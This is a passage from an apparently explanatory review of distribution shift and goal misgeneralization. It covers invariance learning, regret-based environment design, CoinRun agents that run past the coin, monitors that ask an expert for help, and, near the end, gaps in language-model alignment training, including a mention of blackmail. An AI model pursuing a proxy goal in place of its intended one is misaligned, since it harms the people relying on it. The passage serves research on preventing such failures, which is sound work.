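IRM had a clear advantage on coloured digits only when the researchers could use data from the test environment, which a developer doesn't have before deployment. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues had also chosen IRM's settings partly by its test accuracy. Accuracy in the training environments is a poor guide for choosing λ, because relying on colour improves that accuracy.

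DomainBed does not show that invariance learning is useless against shortcuts. In six of its datasets, the environments differ mainly in how the images look, such as photographs versus cartoons, and probably not in how image features relate to labels. The coloured-digit dataset is the exception. On the five natural-image datasets, ordinary training also had help from data augmentation, which varied factors chosen by hand, including random crops, flips and colour changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, which works if the developer happens to remove the ones that change between environments.

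Later comparisons mostly agree with DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites similar results from WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, and from training spread across separate data holders. It also cites a study of ten datasets in which adding unlabelled data often failed to improve on ordinary training. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ordinary training, with further tuning, beat all the recent special methods on DomainBed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that the benchmark may leak information about the test environment, partly because most of its networks start from pretrained weights. If the pretraining data included cartoons, success on cartoons is little evidence of what a model learned from the differences between training environments.

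### Inferring the environments

Many datasets don't record the conditions behind each example, so some methods try to divide the data into environments themselves. EIIL uses an initial model to infer a division in which the cues that model relies on look unstable, then applies invariance learning to the resulting environments. HRM alternates between grouping the examples and learning what is stable across the groups.

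These methods work only if their assumptions about shortcuts are true. EIIL needs the first model to rely mainly on the shortcut, and HRM needs shortcuts to differ more between groups than stable features do. Lin and colleagues proved, as described earlier, that no method can work without some assumption of this kind. On their coloured digits, EIIL failed when colour was the stable cue. LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong, scored only 21.2% when shape was the stable cue. IRM, which was given the true environments, scored 66.4% with shape as the stable cue and 84.7% with colour.

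Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses extra information that is often easy to record, such as the time or place of each example. It learns to divide the data by this information in whatever way makes the invariance penalty largest, while the model learns to keep the penalty small. In their experiments it did about as well as IRM with the true environments. This works only if the extra information is related to how the shortcut varies. If a watermark is equally common in every month, for example, dividing pictures by date will not reveal it. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting on arbitrary variables may create new spurious relations and destroy the stable one.

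### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They trained classifiers to judge whether book reviews were helpful, to sort news articles by topic and to tell thrillers from romances by their plots. For each task they created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted an extra word throughout the text, chosen according to the label. In the second, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they selected examples so that a feature of the text tended to agree with the label. The shortcut was typically 70% reliable in one training environment and 90% in the other, and its correlation with the label was reversed in the test data.

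IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On book reviews with inserted words, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. Under familiar conditions, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points. The researchers also varied the difference between the two environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training when there was no difference, gained from even a small one, and tended to improve as the difference grew.

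They also used a shortcut already in the data, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. They sampled two training environments in which gender matched the stereotype 99% and 80% of the time, then reversed the link for the test. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% to 79%.

The method was less successful when the shortcut had a meaning of its own. The researchers added "Morgan Freeman" mostly to positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly to negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

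These results show that IRM can remove a shortcut when the environments expose it. Grunenwald and colleagues knew each shortcut and built the environments around it, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut could not do. They also trained only a linear layer on a fixed language model, where IRM has fewer ways to fail than in a full network. They describe an earlier natural language inference study in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but more when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

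### Which datasets to gather

Invariance learning replaces the choice of factors with a choice of datasets. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much this choice can affect accuracy. Its experiments began with three sets of coloured digits, where colour pointed to the right label in two sets and to the wrong one in the third, on which accuracy was poor. Adding a fourth set left a large gap between the worst and the typical accuracy if colour pointed to the right label in that set, and a much smaller gap if it pointed to the wrong one.

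For the warehouse robot, one site with 90-centimetre tables would rule out always lowering the arm to 75 centimetres, but ten more sites with standard tables would not, however much their lamps and floors differed. Choosing sites takes less detailed knowledge than listing factors, because a site in an older building or another country may have a different table height along with many other differences. But developers still have to guess which sites will differ in the ways that matter, and going by Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold, they may need more sites than there are nuisances. Targeted augmentation can work with fewer sites, but only for nuisances that someone has named.

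## Letting an adversary choose the training situations

Developers who work in a simulator can generate as many situations as their computing budget allows, so they don't have to wait for varied sites. In unsupervised environment design, a second process called the adversary searches these situations for ones the current policy handles badly, and the policy trains on them.

The adversary chooses among levels, each of which is one complete setting of the simulated world's free parameters, such as one maze layout, or one warehouse with a 90-centimetre table and a slippery box. As the policy improves, the adversary switches to levels that are still hard for the policy. Domain randomization, which maximizes average return over a fixed distribution of levels, is the special case in which the adversary has no preference among levels.

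### Why the adversary looks for regret

An adversary that looked for the lowest return would soon find levels that no policy can solve. Regret avoids this problem. It is the return the best policy would get in a level minus the return the current policy gets:

*G*(π; θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where θ is the level, π is the current policy and *V* is the expected return. For the warehouse robot, with returns between 0 and 1, the figures might be:

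| Level | Current return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-centimetre table | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 90-centimetre table | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Table beyond the arm's reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes return picks the table beyond reach, from which the robot can learn nothing, while one that maximizes regret picks the 90-centimetre table.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tested a return-minimizing adversary in mazes where a simulated mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. The mouse cannot reach the cheese in about 18% of the usual random mazes. For most training distributions, such mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's collection, and the resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

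Developers rarely know the best possible return in a level, so they have to estimate it. Dennis and colleagues introduced the field in 2020 with PAIRED, which trains two agents on the same levels and uses the second agent's return as the estimate. A third network learns to design levels where the second agent's return exceeds the first's by a large margin. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that PAIRED often produced simple car-racing tracks that happened to suit the second agent.

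### Prioritized level replay and ACCEL

Prioritized level replay (PLR) has no designer network. It draws levels at random and returns to the ones that seem most worth practising. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, scored each level by the size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return there. They replayed level *i* with probability

*P*(*i*) = (1 − ρ) × *P*_score(*i*) + ρ × *P*_stale(*i*).

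*P*_score depends on the level's rank. In the simplest setting, the levels ranked first, second and third have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. *P*_stale grows with the time since the level last came up, because the policy has changed since the level was scored. The developer chooses ρ to balance the two. The method significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of 16 Procgen games.

The 2021 paper replaced the prediction errors with estimates of regret and stopped updating the policy on newly drawn levels. The theoretical guarantee depends on excluding those updates. Suppose a fraction *p* of training comes from regret-based replay and the rest from random levels. At equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the adversary can gain by changing alone, the policy's worst-case regret may exceed the lowest achievable by up to 2(1 − *p*) times the range of possible returns. When *p* is 0.5,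 this bound equals the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. If the policy trains only on replayed levels, *p* is 1 and the excess is zero.

This version, robust PLR, repeats the following steps:

1. Choose at random whether to explore or to train.
2. To explore, draw new levels from the developer's base distribution, run the policy in them without updating it, and estimate its regret in each.
3. To train, draw levels from a stored collection, favouring those with high regret, update the policy on them, and estimate its regret again.
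4. Keep the levels with the highest regret in the collection and drop the others.

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a step after each round of training. It makes small random edits to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and stores the edited copies with high regret. It can therefore build up many variants of a rare but useful level, while PLR gets another only when the base distribution produces one.

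### The agent that ran past the coin

A policy can do well in almost every training level and still have learned the wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization. The coin's position never varied in training, so running to the end was a shortcut that always worked.

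The agent learned the right goal when 2% of the training levels had the coin elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when such levels are rarer.

### Two theorems about rare levels

Their theory compares a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the top left corner, where the cheese usually is. All returns lie between 0 and 1. In most training levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level separates the goals if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a true return more than *C* below the best possible. Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β their share in deployment.

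The first theorem covers ordinary training, which seeks the highest average return but in practice only gets within some small distance ε of it. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

*V*(π; training) ≥ max over π′ of *V*(π′; training) − ε

and

*V*(π; deployment) < max over π′ of *V*(π′; deployment) − β*C*.

For example, suppose 1% of training levels separate the goals. A policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the optimum. If training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, the objective does not rule this policy out. If every deployment level separates the goals and *C* is 0.9, the policy loses more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Whether training finds it depends on what the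 network learns most easily.

The second theorem covers minimax regret, which seeks the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary picks the levels. Let Λ be any distribution over levels. If

max over Λ of *G*(π; Λ) ≤ min over π′ of max over Λ of *G*(π′; Λ) + ε,

then

*V*(π; deployment) ≥ max over π′ of *V*(π′; deployment) − ε.

This result does not depend on α or β. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. One policy can then act perfectly in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, and any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on every distribution. In the example, the adversary would present only separating levels, and ignoring the cheese would lead to a regret of more than 0.9 instead of 0.01. If the adversary is imperfect but always gets within η of the highest regret, the regret in deployment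 is at most ε + η.

### Results in three worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained policies in three kinds of maze and tested them on separating levels. They varied the share of separating levels in the base distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The last column gives the approximate share that plain domain randomization needed to learn the true goal.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
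|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 10% |

In the third world, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key made sense. The separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time.

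The policies that failed were still competent. They did well in levels that did not separate the intended goal from the proxy goal, and they scored highly on the proxy goal in levels that did.

The researchers ran robust PLR and ACCEL with two estimates of regret. The first was the highest return ever recorded in a level minus the policy's latest average return there. The second used the true maximum return, which a solver found in keys-and-chests by checking 21,600 possible collection sequences per level. Developers would not have such a solver for most real tasks, so the results with it show what better estimates could achieve.

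In cheese-in-the-corner, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal when 1% of levels separated the goals, and some needed even fewer. ACCEL with the solver was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of these levels tested. In nearly every case, the adversary picked separating levels much more often than the base distribution supplied them, as the theory predicts. But maps of performance by cheese position showed blind spots in some methods' policies.

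The exception was keys-and-chests with the recorded-return estimate, where ACCEL did worse than plain randomization. With only three chests in a separating level, a policy rarely gets a high return by luck, so the highest recorded return is well below the true maximum and the estimated regret is too low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility worsened the result, because it could fill its collection with levels that the biased estimate ranked highly.

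In cheese-on-a-dish with 0.1% separating levels, plain randomization gradually learned the true goal when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With rarer separating levels, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because they also evaluated levels they did not train on.

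The form of the input mattered too. In cheese-on-a-dish, the policy's input marked the dish in six layers of the image and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When both had one layer, even plain randomization was somewhat robust with few separating levels. Adding layers for the dish made plain randomization much more likely to fail but barely affected the regret-based methods. The 1% and 10% thresholds are therefore specific to these set-ups, and a developer can't use them as a general rule for how much variation to include.

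The researchers also tested robustness to values not seen in training. During training, the cheese could move only within a small region around the corner, but in testing it could be anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with regret-based methods still learned to find it in some cases, while those trained with plain randomization did poorly for every region size.

### Where the guarantee stops

The second theorem covers every distribution over the specified space of levels, but it doesn't cover levels outside that space. An adversary can't vary table height if the simulator has no parameter for it, and neither can the algorithms that widen simulator ranges.

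An adversary can only choose levels that its generator or edits can produce, as the experiments with no separating levels in the base distribution show. Robust PLR only replays levels it has drawn, so it never trained on a separating level. The main version of ACCEL also failed, because its edits moved walls and starting points but never changed whether a level separated the goals. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits put the cheese anywhere in the maze, or swap the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its collection with separating levels and learned the true goal. The developer therefore has to write an edit that can move the cheese, even without knowing that the policy will head for the corner.

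The theorem also assumes correct rewards in the rare levels. In these mazes, the program always rewarded reaching the cheese, wherever it was. If a faulty reward function instead rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, a policy that went to the cheese would show high regret. The adversary would keep presenting those levels until the policy stopped going to the cheese. Developers are also least likely to have checked the reward in rare situations. If no separating level is available, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help.

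#### Regret that training cannot remove

The guarantee weakens further when the policy can't tell which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with the goal on the right. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong side earns −1. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 however long it trains.

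The world also contains ordinary mazes in which the goal is visible and worth 0.9, so regret there is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will keep presenting the two T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. An agent that fails at them still meets the minimax condition, because its worst-case regret is as low as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such worlds by adding a term to the permitted loss. For a deployment made up of ordinary mazes, that term is 1, which is more than the 0.9 the agent could lose, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee there.

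Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Their method, ReMiDi, first finds a minimax-regret policy, then fixes its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. A new adversary then searches the remaining levels, and the policy learns new behaviour only in situations where its behaviour is not yet fixed. Repeating this keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels, but continuing until an adversary has chosen every level is infeasible in practice. In tests with high unavoidable regret, ReMiDi significantly outperformed standard methods.

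### Better estimates, or a different score

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the usual regret estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task. They sorted 2,500 levels by how often a trained policy solved them. One common estimate, based on the highest recorded return, rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the policy had already mastered. Another was so noisy that it ranked many solved levels alongside useful ones. True regret worked well in settings where the researchers could compute it, but computing it directly is computationally demanding. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FARR, a method that trains a separate best policy for every setting it evaluates.

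Rutherford and colleagues instead score a level by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the policy's success rate on that level. This "learnability" is highest at *p* = 0.5 and zero for levels the policy always or never solves. Their method tests the policy on random levels, keeps those with the highest scores (for example, 1,000 out of 5,000) and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. It outperformed domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL on four sets of tasks.

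Learnability may be a less suitable score against goal misgeneralization. Nobody had tested it for this purpose when Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote their paper. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate of zero in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so that maze's learnability is zero, although its regret is close to 1. The score would pick out such mazes only if the mouse sometimes reached the cheese by accident. The recorded-return estimate has a similar weakness, since it is zero until the mouse has reached the cheese in that maze at least once.

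### Worlds written by language models

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) enlarged the space of levels by having a language model write them as code for Craftax, a survival game with a long sequence of achievements. The language model receives an earlier level and the agent's success rates, then writes a program for a new level. The program can change the layout, starting equipment, combat rules and goal. Agents trained this way had a 17% higher mean return than the strongest alternative and sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won.

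The levels needed an extra reward for reaching their stated goals. Without it, agents collected the game's easy early rewards instead, and the language model could not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goals the agent was ignoring. The method selects levels by learnability and is meant to train agents to master one known game, so the results don't show how well it prepares an agent for an unknown shift. The fixed game engine still limits what the code can change.

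*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed engine with a language model that writes complete tasks in Python, including their rules and reward functions, and then learns to solve them. The model also writes a hint for each task. The average return with the hint minus the average without it estimates regret. A task that the model fails even with the hint scores near zero, as an unsolvable task should.

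For a model with 30 billion parameters, the average score on eight reasoning and coding benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on a fixed, hand-built set of environments. The variety of tasks depended on basing each one on a document from a large collection. Without these documents, the best average was 53.5, and at one stage the model wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The regret estimate was less reliable for smaller models. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, it was negative for long stretches because the hints misled them, although both models still improved.

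In the version that Liu and colleagues trained, estimated regret makes up only 40% of the reward for writing a task. The other 60% favours tasks that the model solves 40% to 60% of the time. This discourages the situations that matter most for goal misgeneralization, where a policy consistently fails because it is pursuing a different goal. It is also harder to ensure that the rewards are correct, because the model writes the reward functions. Automatic checks confirm that the code runs and, for tasks with software tools, that some tool can meet each success criterion, but a task can pass these checks and still reward the wrong behaviour.

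## Testing on held-out factors, and detecting or adapting to a new shift

Every method described so far leaves some factors unvaried, often because nobody thought of them. Developers can roughly estimate how much damage such a factor might do by leaving a known factor unvaried in training and then varying it in testing. They can also build a system that detects or adapts to a new shift in deployment.

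### Leaving out a known factor

To run such a test, developers keep one listed factor constant in training, then test with that factor changed. They call this the held-out factor, and they repeat the process for each of the others.

Peng and colleagues ran a version of this test with their puck-pushing arm. They trained extra policies with one part of the randomization switched off and tried each policy on the real robot:

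| Left out of the randomization | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Mass of the arm's links | 64% | 22 |
| Friction of the puck | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The real arm had its own timing, noise and friction, so nobody had to guess how far to vary each factor in the test. Leaving any one factor out of the training variation would have lowered performance by 25 to 64 percentage points, although the small numbers of trials leave wide margins of error. The largest drops came from omitting timing and sensor noise, which a team thinking about pucks and tables might well list after mass and friction.

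Newer tests hold out broader kinds of change. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark suite for models that predict how road users will move, has separate tests for irrelevant road users, hidden dangers and road layouts absent from training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It aims to predict what an agent will do in a new environment from the pipeline alone.

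### Why the results are only a rough guide

The factors on a list are not a random sample of all factors. Some were listed because they caused an earlier failure, and these probably matter more than the average unlisted factor, which would make the test too pessimistic.

Other biases make held-out tests too optimistic. Listed factors tend to come in families, so training usually still includes factors similar to the one held out. Yin and colleagues' networks, for example, coped with impulse noise after training on two other kinds of noise. Developers can reduce this bias by holding out a whole family, such as every factor that changes the geometry of the scene. The effect of their own knowledge is harder to remove. A warehouse team that has table height in mind may give the robot a height sensor, even if the simulated table's height never changes. The team would not have done this for a factor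 it had never considered.

Nobody can calculate the net bias, because that would require a sample of factors nobody has named. A poor score on most held-out factors is a good reason to distrust a training method, but a good score is weaker evidence for it.

The test also loses value with use. Suppose a team compares 20 versions of a policy at a held-out table height, with 25 trials each, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. The best score will be about 78% on average, so the team will overrate the version it picks by about 18 points. Fresh trials would correct that error. But if the team had kept changing the design until it worked at the new height, table height would have become a training target, and even fresh trials would no longer show how the robot handles a factor that nobody considered.

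Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that earlier methods for avoiding shortcuts use labelled data from the target distribution to tune their settings. IRM's advantage on the coloured digits in DomainBed depended on such tuning. Developers can guard against this by reserving a few factors for a final test and replacing them once anyone has used the result to change the system.

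### Detecting unfamiliar input and asking for help

A system in an unfamiliar situation could hand control to an expert. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far end and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved, and the expert chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help.

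The agent asked whenever a measure of unfamiliarity crossed a threshold. Some measures used the agent's action probabilities. For example, it might ask when its preferred action had a lower probability than on 80% of training steps. Others used an anomaly detector, which scored how unusual the game image or the agent's internal features were.

All these methods did better than playing without help. But asking for help at random moments, just as often, worked significantly better than the methods based on action probabilities and about as well as the anomaly detector. With the probability-based methods, the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

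To find out why, the researchers trained two more policies for asking, this time on the levels with moved coins. The policy given the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. The network did not need to encode the coin during training, so a detector that relies on those features can't detect that the coin has moved.

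*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods across 19 environments, including other games and a simulated robot arm. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random was again surprisingly strong. Policies trained on the test conditions did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments, so the timing of requests could often be improved.

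Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Danesh and colleagues simulated deployment by deliberately training a weak agent on few tasks and using the normal agent as the expert. To set how weak the first agent should be, they had to know how well the normal agent did on the test tasks. A developer with no sample of deployment doesn't have that figure, although Danesh and colleagues call this a minimal assumption.

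Asking for help therefore works only if the new condition affects what the detector measures before any harm occurs, and if a competent helper is available.

### Inferring the new conditions from recent experience

A robot can often infer what has changed by how its body or an object responds. Peng and colleagues gave their main policy a memory of past states and actions. If a puck slides further than expected, for instance, the memory holds evidence of low friction. On the real arm, this policy succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 67% for a policy that saw only the current state and 70% for one that also received the last eight states and actions. The policy with memory succeeded 91% of the time after the researchers stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid.

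Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, made the inference a separate step for a four-legged robot. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, trains in simulation in two phases:

1. A walking policy learns with access to 17 true values, including friction, payload, motor strength and terrain height. An encoder compresses these into eight numbers that the policy uses to adjust its gait.
2. An adaptation module learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions, since the true values are not available on a real robot.

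On the robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second while the policy acts 100 times a second.

In simulated tests with ranges slightly wider than in training, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for randomization without adaptation and 76.2% with access to the true values. Estimating the physical parameters directly, instead of the eight numbers, gave only 56.5%. The real robot walked down stairs in 70% of trials, although training had included no stairs. It also carried 12 kilograms, twice the heaviest load in training, with a high success rate.

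The researchers say that training should cover the situations the robot will meet. The stairs and the heavy load suggest that it need not include every one. The module estimates how the gait should change, so it may respond usefully to a cause that was absent from training if that cause affects the legs in a familiar way. If the effect is unlike anything in training, there is no reason to expect a useful estimate.

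*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) shows how narrow adaptation can be. Its system had expert policies for a torso three or five times its normal mass. When the torso was only twice its normal mass, the system used the experts 70% of the time, and the average score went from 40.1 to 35.9, a difference small enough to be chance. When friction or damping changed, the system left the original policy in control about 99% of the time, which avoided harm but did not adapt to the change.

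### Keeping several hypotheses or strategies

Training normally produces one model, even when many fit the data equally well, but developers can keep several and choose between them later. Lee and colleagues do this with DivDis, which trains a network with several output layers, or heads. Every head has to predict the training labels correctly. Training also reduces the mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabelled images from the target distribution. Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would be using the same features.

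If all the training cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, one DivDis head may learn the animal and another the background. The developer then labels the target images on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the most accurate head. In tests where a shortcut matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 target labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods with 128. DivDis needs unlabelled target images in which the cues point to different labels, and one of the heads must have learned the right cue.

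*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2020) applies a similar idea to actions. Its method, SMERL, trains several policies in one environment without varying it. A policy earns a bonus for visiting states that distinguish it from the others, but only while its return stays within a set distance of the best known return. In deployment, the robot tries each policy once and keeps the one that scores highest.

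The table shows scores for five such policies on a simulated running robot when a force briefly pushes one of its joints. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

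Policy 5 was the best in training conditions but the second worst at a force of 300. Policy 3, which had been the worst in training, was the best at 500. At 900, none of the policies did well.

SMERL's theory covers new conditions in which the best policy would also have performed nearly as well as possible in training, and would behave the same way in both settings. It doesn't cover a taller warehouse table. In the simulator, locating the surface and always lowering the arm to 75 centimetres produce identical movements, so SMERL's bonus doesn't reward learning both. DivDis might separate the two rules, but only with images of the taller tables, which the developers don't have before deployment.

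### TuckBox: a change that the camera could not see

The TuckBox experiment, first described in *CUPID* (2025), is a hard case for all three responses. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations a person slid the bin into place, and in 40 they first picked it up and set it down in front of the shelf. The trained policy always slid the bin. The researchers then altered the bin's mass distribution without changing its appearance. Sliding became unreliable, and the policy failed in every trial.

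*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in how the world responds to actions from changes in what the agent observes. TuckBox is a change in the response. Before the robot touches the bin, the camera images have the same distribution as in training, so any detector that flags 5% of ordinary images will also flag 5% of images of the altered bin. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, whereas a small push can reveal how it responds to force.

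Once the robot starts to push, a detector has more evidence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that check for inconsistent actions and poor progress, and tests them on tasks such as closing a box. Such a monitor could have stopped the robot and called a person, but only after the slide had begun to go wrong.

Adaptation could have helped if the demonstrations had included bins with different mass distributions. A policy with memory might then have learned to push the bin gently, then pick it up if it moved oddly. The demonstrations showed only the ordinary bin, so they contained no examples of changing strategy after an odd movement.

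Keeping both strategies suits this case best, because picking up the bin worked before and after the change. A robot with a separate policy for each strategy could have tried sliding the bin, failed once and switched to picking it up. It would have needed a way to recognise the failure, and the bin would have had to stay within reach. Labelling images, as in DivDis, would not have identified the right strategy, because no image of the untouched bin shows which one will work.

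The researchers did make such a choice, but between deployments. Their method, also called CUPID, estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in a trial, and counts a success as +1 and a failure as −1. After 25 trials, it gave low scores to the sliding demonstrations behind the failures. Policies retrained on the data it selected picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Methods that favoured smooth, consistent demonstrations did not fix the problem, because they gave lower quality ratings to the more varied pick-up demonstrations. The selected data also improved π0 when the researchers fine-tuned it on this task, which suggests that it had not learned to avoid the fragile strategy from its broad pretraining.

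## What to vary in alignment training for language models

Alignment training teaches a language model to behave as its developers intend, and it too covers only a small sample of the situations in which people will use the model. The factors to vary are features of a conversation or job, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives the model) and the tools (programs the model can call, such as an email client). An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a job over many steps.

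| Factor | A common case in training | A possible change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Dangerous chemicals | Accounting fraud |
| System prompt | One line, or none | Several pages of company instructions |
| Available tools | None | Email, files and a code editor |
| Autonomy | A person reads every reply | The model works alone for hours |
| Language | English | Swahili |
| Length | One short question | Hundreds of emails |
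| Kind of decision | Whether to answer a harmful request | What to do with a secret found during a job |
| Who faces the dilemma | The user | The model itself |

For many ethical questions, most of these factors are nuisances. Blackmail is equally wrong in Swahili and English, whether or not the model has an email tool. The system prompt, however, is often a signal. A question about lethal doses may deserve a full answer on a hospital's internal system and a more careful one on a public website, so developers who vary the system prompt have to adjust the correct response to match. They also can't cover every combination of factors, since eight factors with four values each produce 65,536 combinations.

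Leaving a factor unvaried can do harm even if every training example is sensible. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an early attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question leaves out something important. All the examples used questions of that kind, and the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?"

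### A prompt that never changes

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, studied the effect of keeping instructions constant during training. They trained language models to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using 3,981 examples of a position and a good move. Every training prompt told the model to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". Some test prompts asked for other labels, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. The models played well under the original instructions, but under the new ones their success rate rose briefly during training and then fell almost to zero.

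The models might have lost the ability to solve the puzzle, or they might have been ignoring the new labels. To find out which, the researchers asked for numbers but graded the answers against the old words. The models scored about as well as they had under the original instructions, so they were still solving the puzzle but answering with the old words.

The researchers then replaced the four labels with random words in every training example and explained each word's meaning in the prompt. The models became much better at following labels they had never seen, and their performance under the original instructions hardly changed. For larger grids and extra boxes, the researchers added worked reasoning to the examples. Using both changes prepared the models for new labels and harder puzzles.

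### The Claude 4 case

The training data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, had a similar gap in a more serious area. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of the data used to teach these models to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. Such data had been enough while people mostly used the models for conversation.

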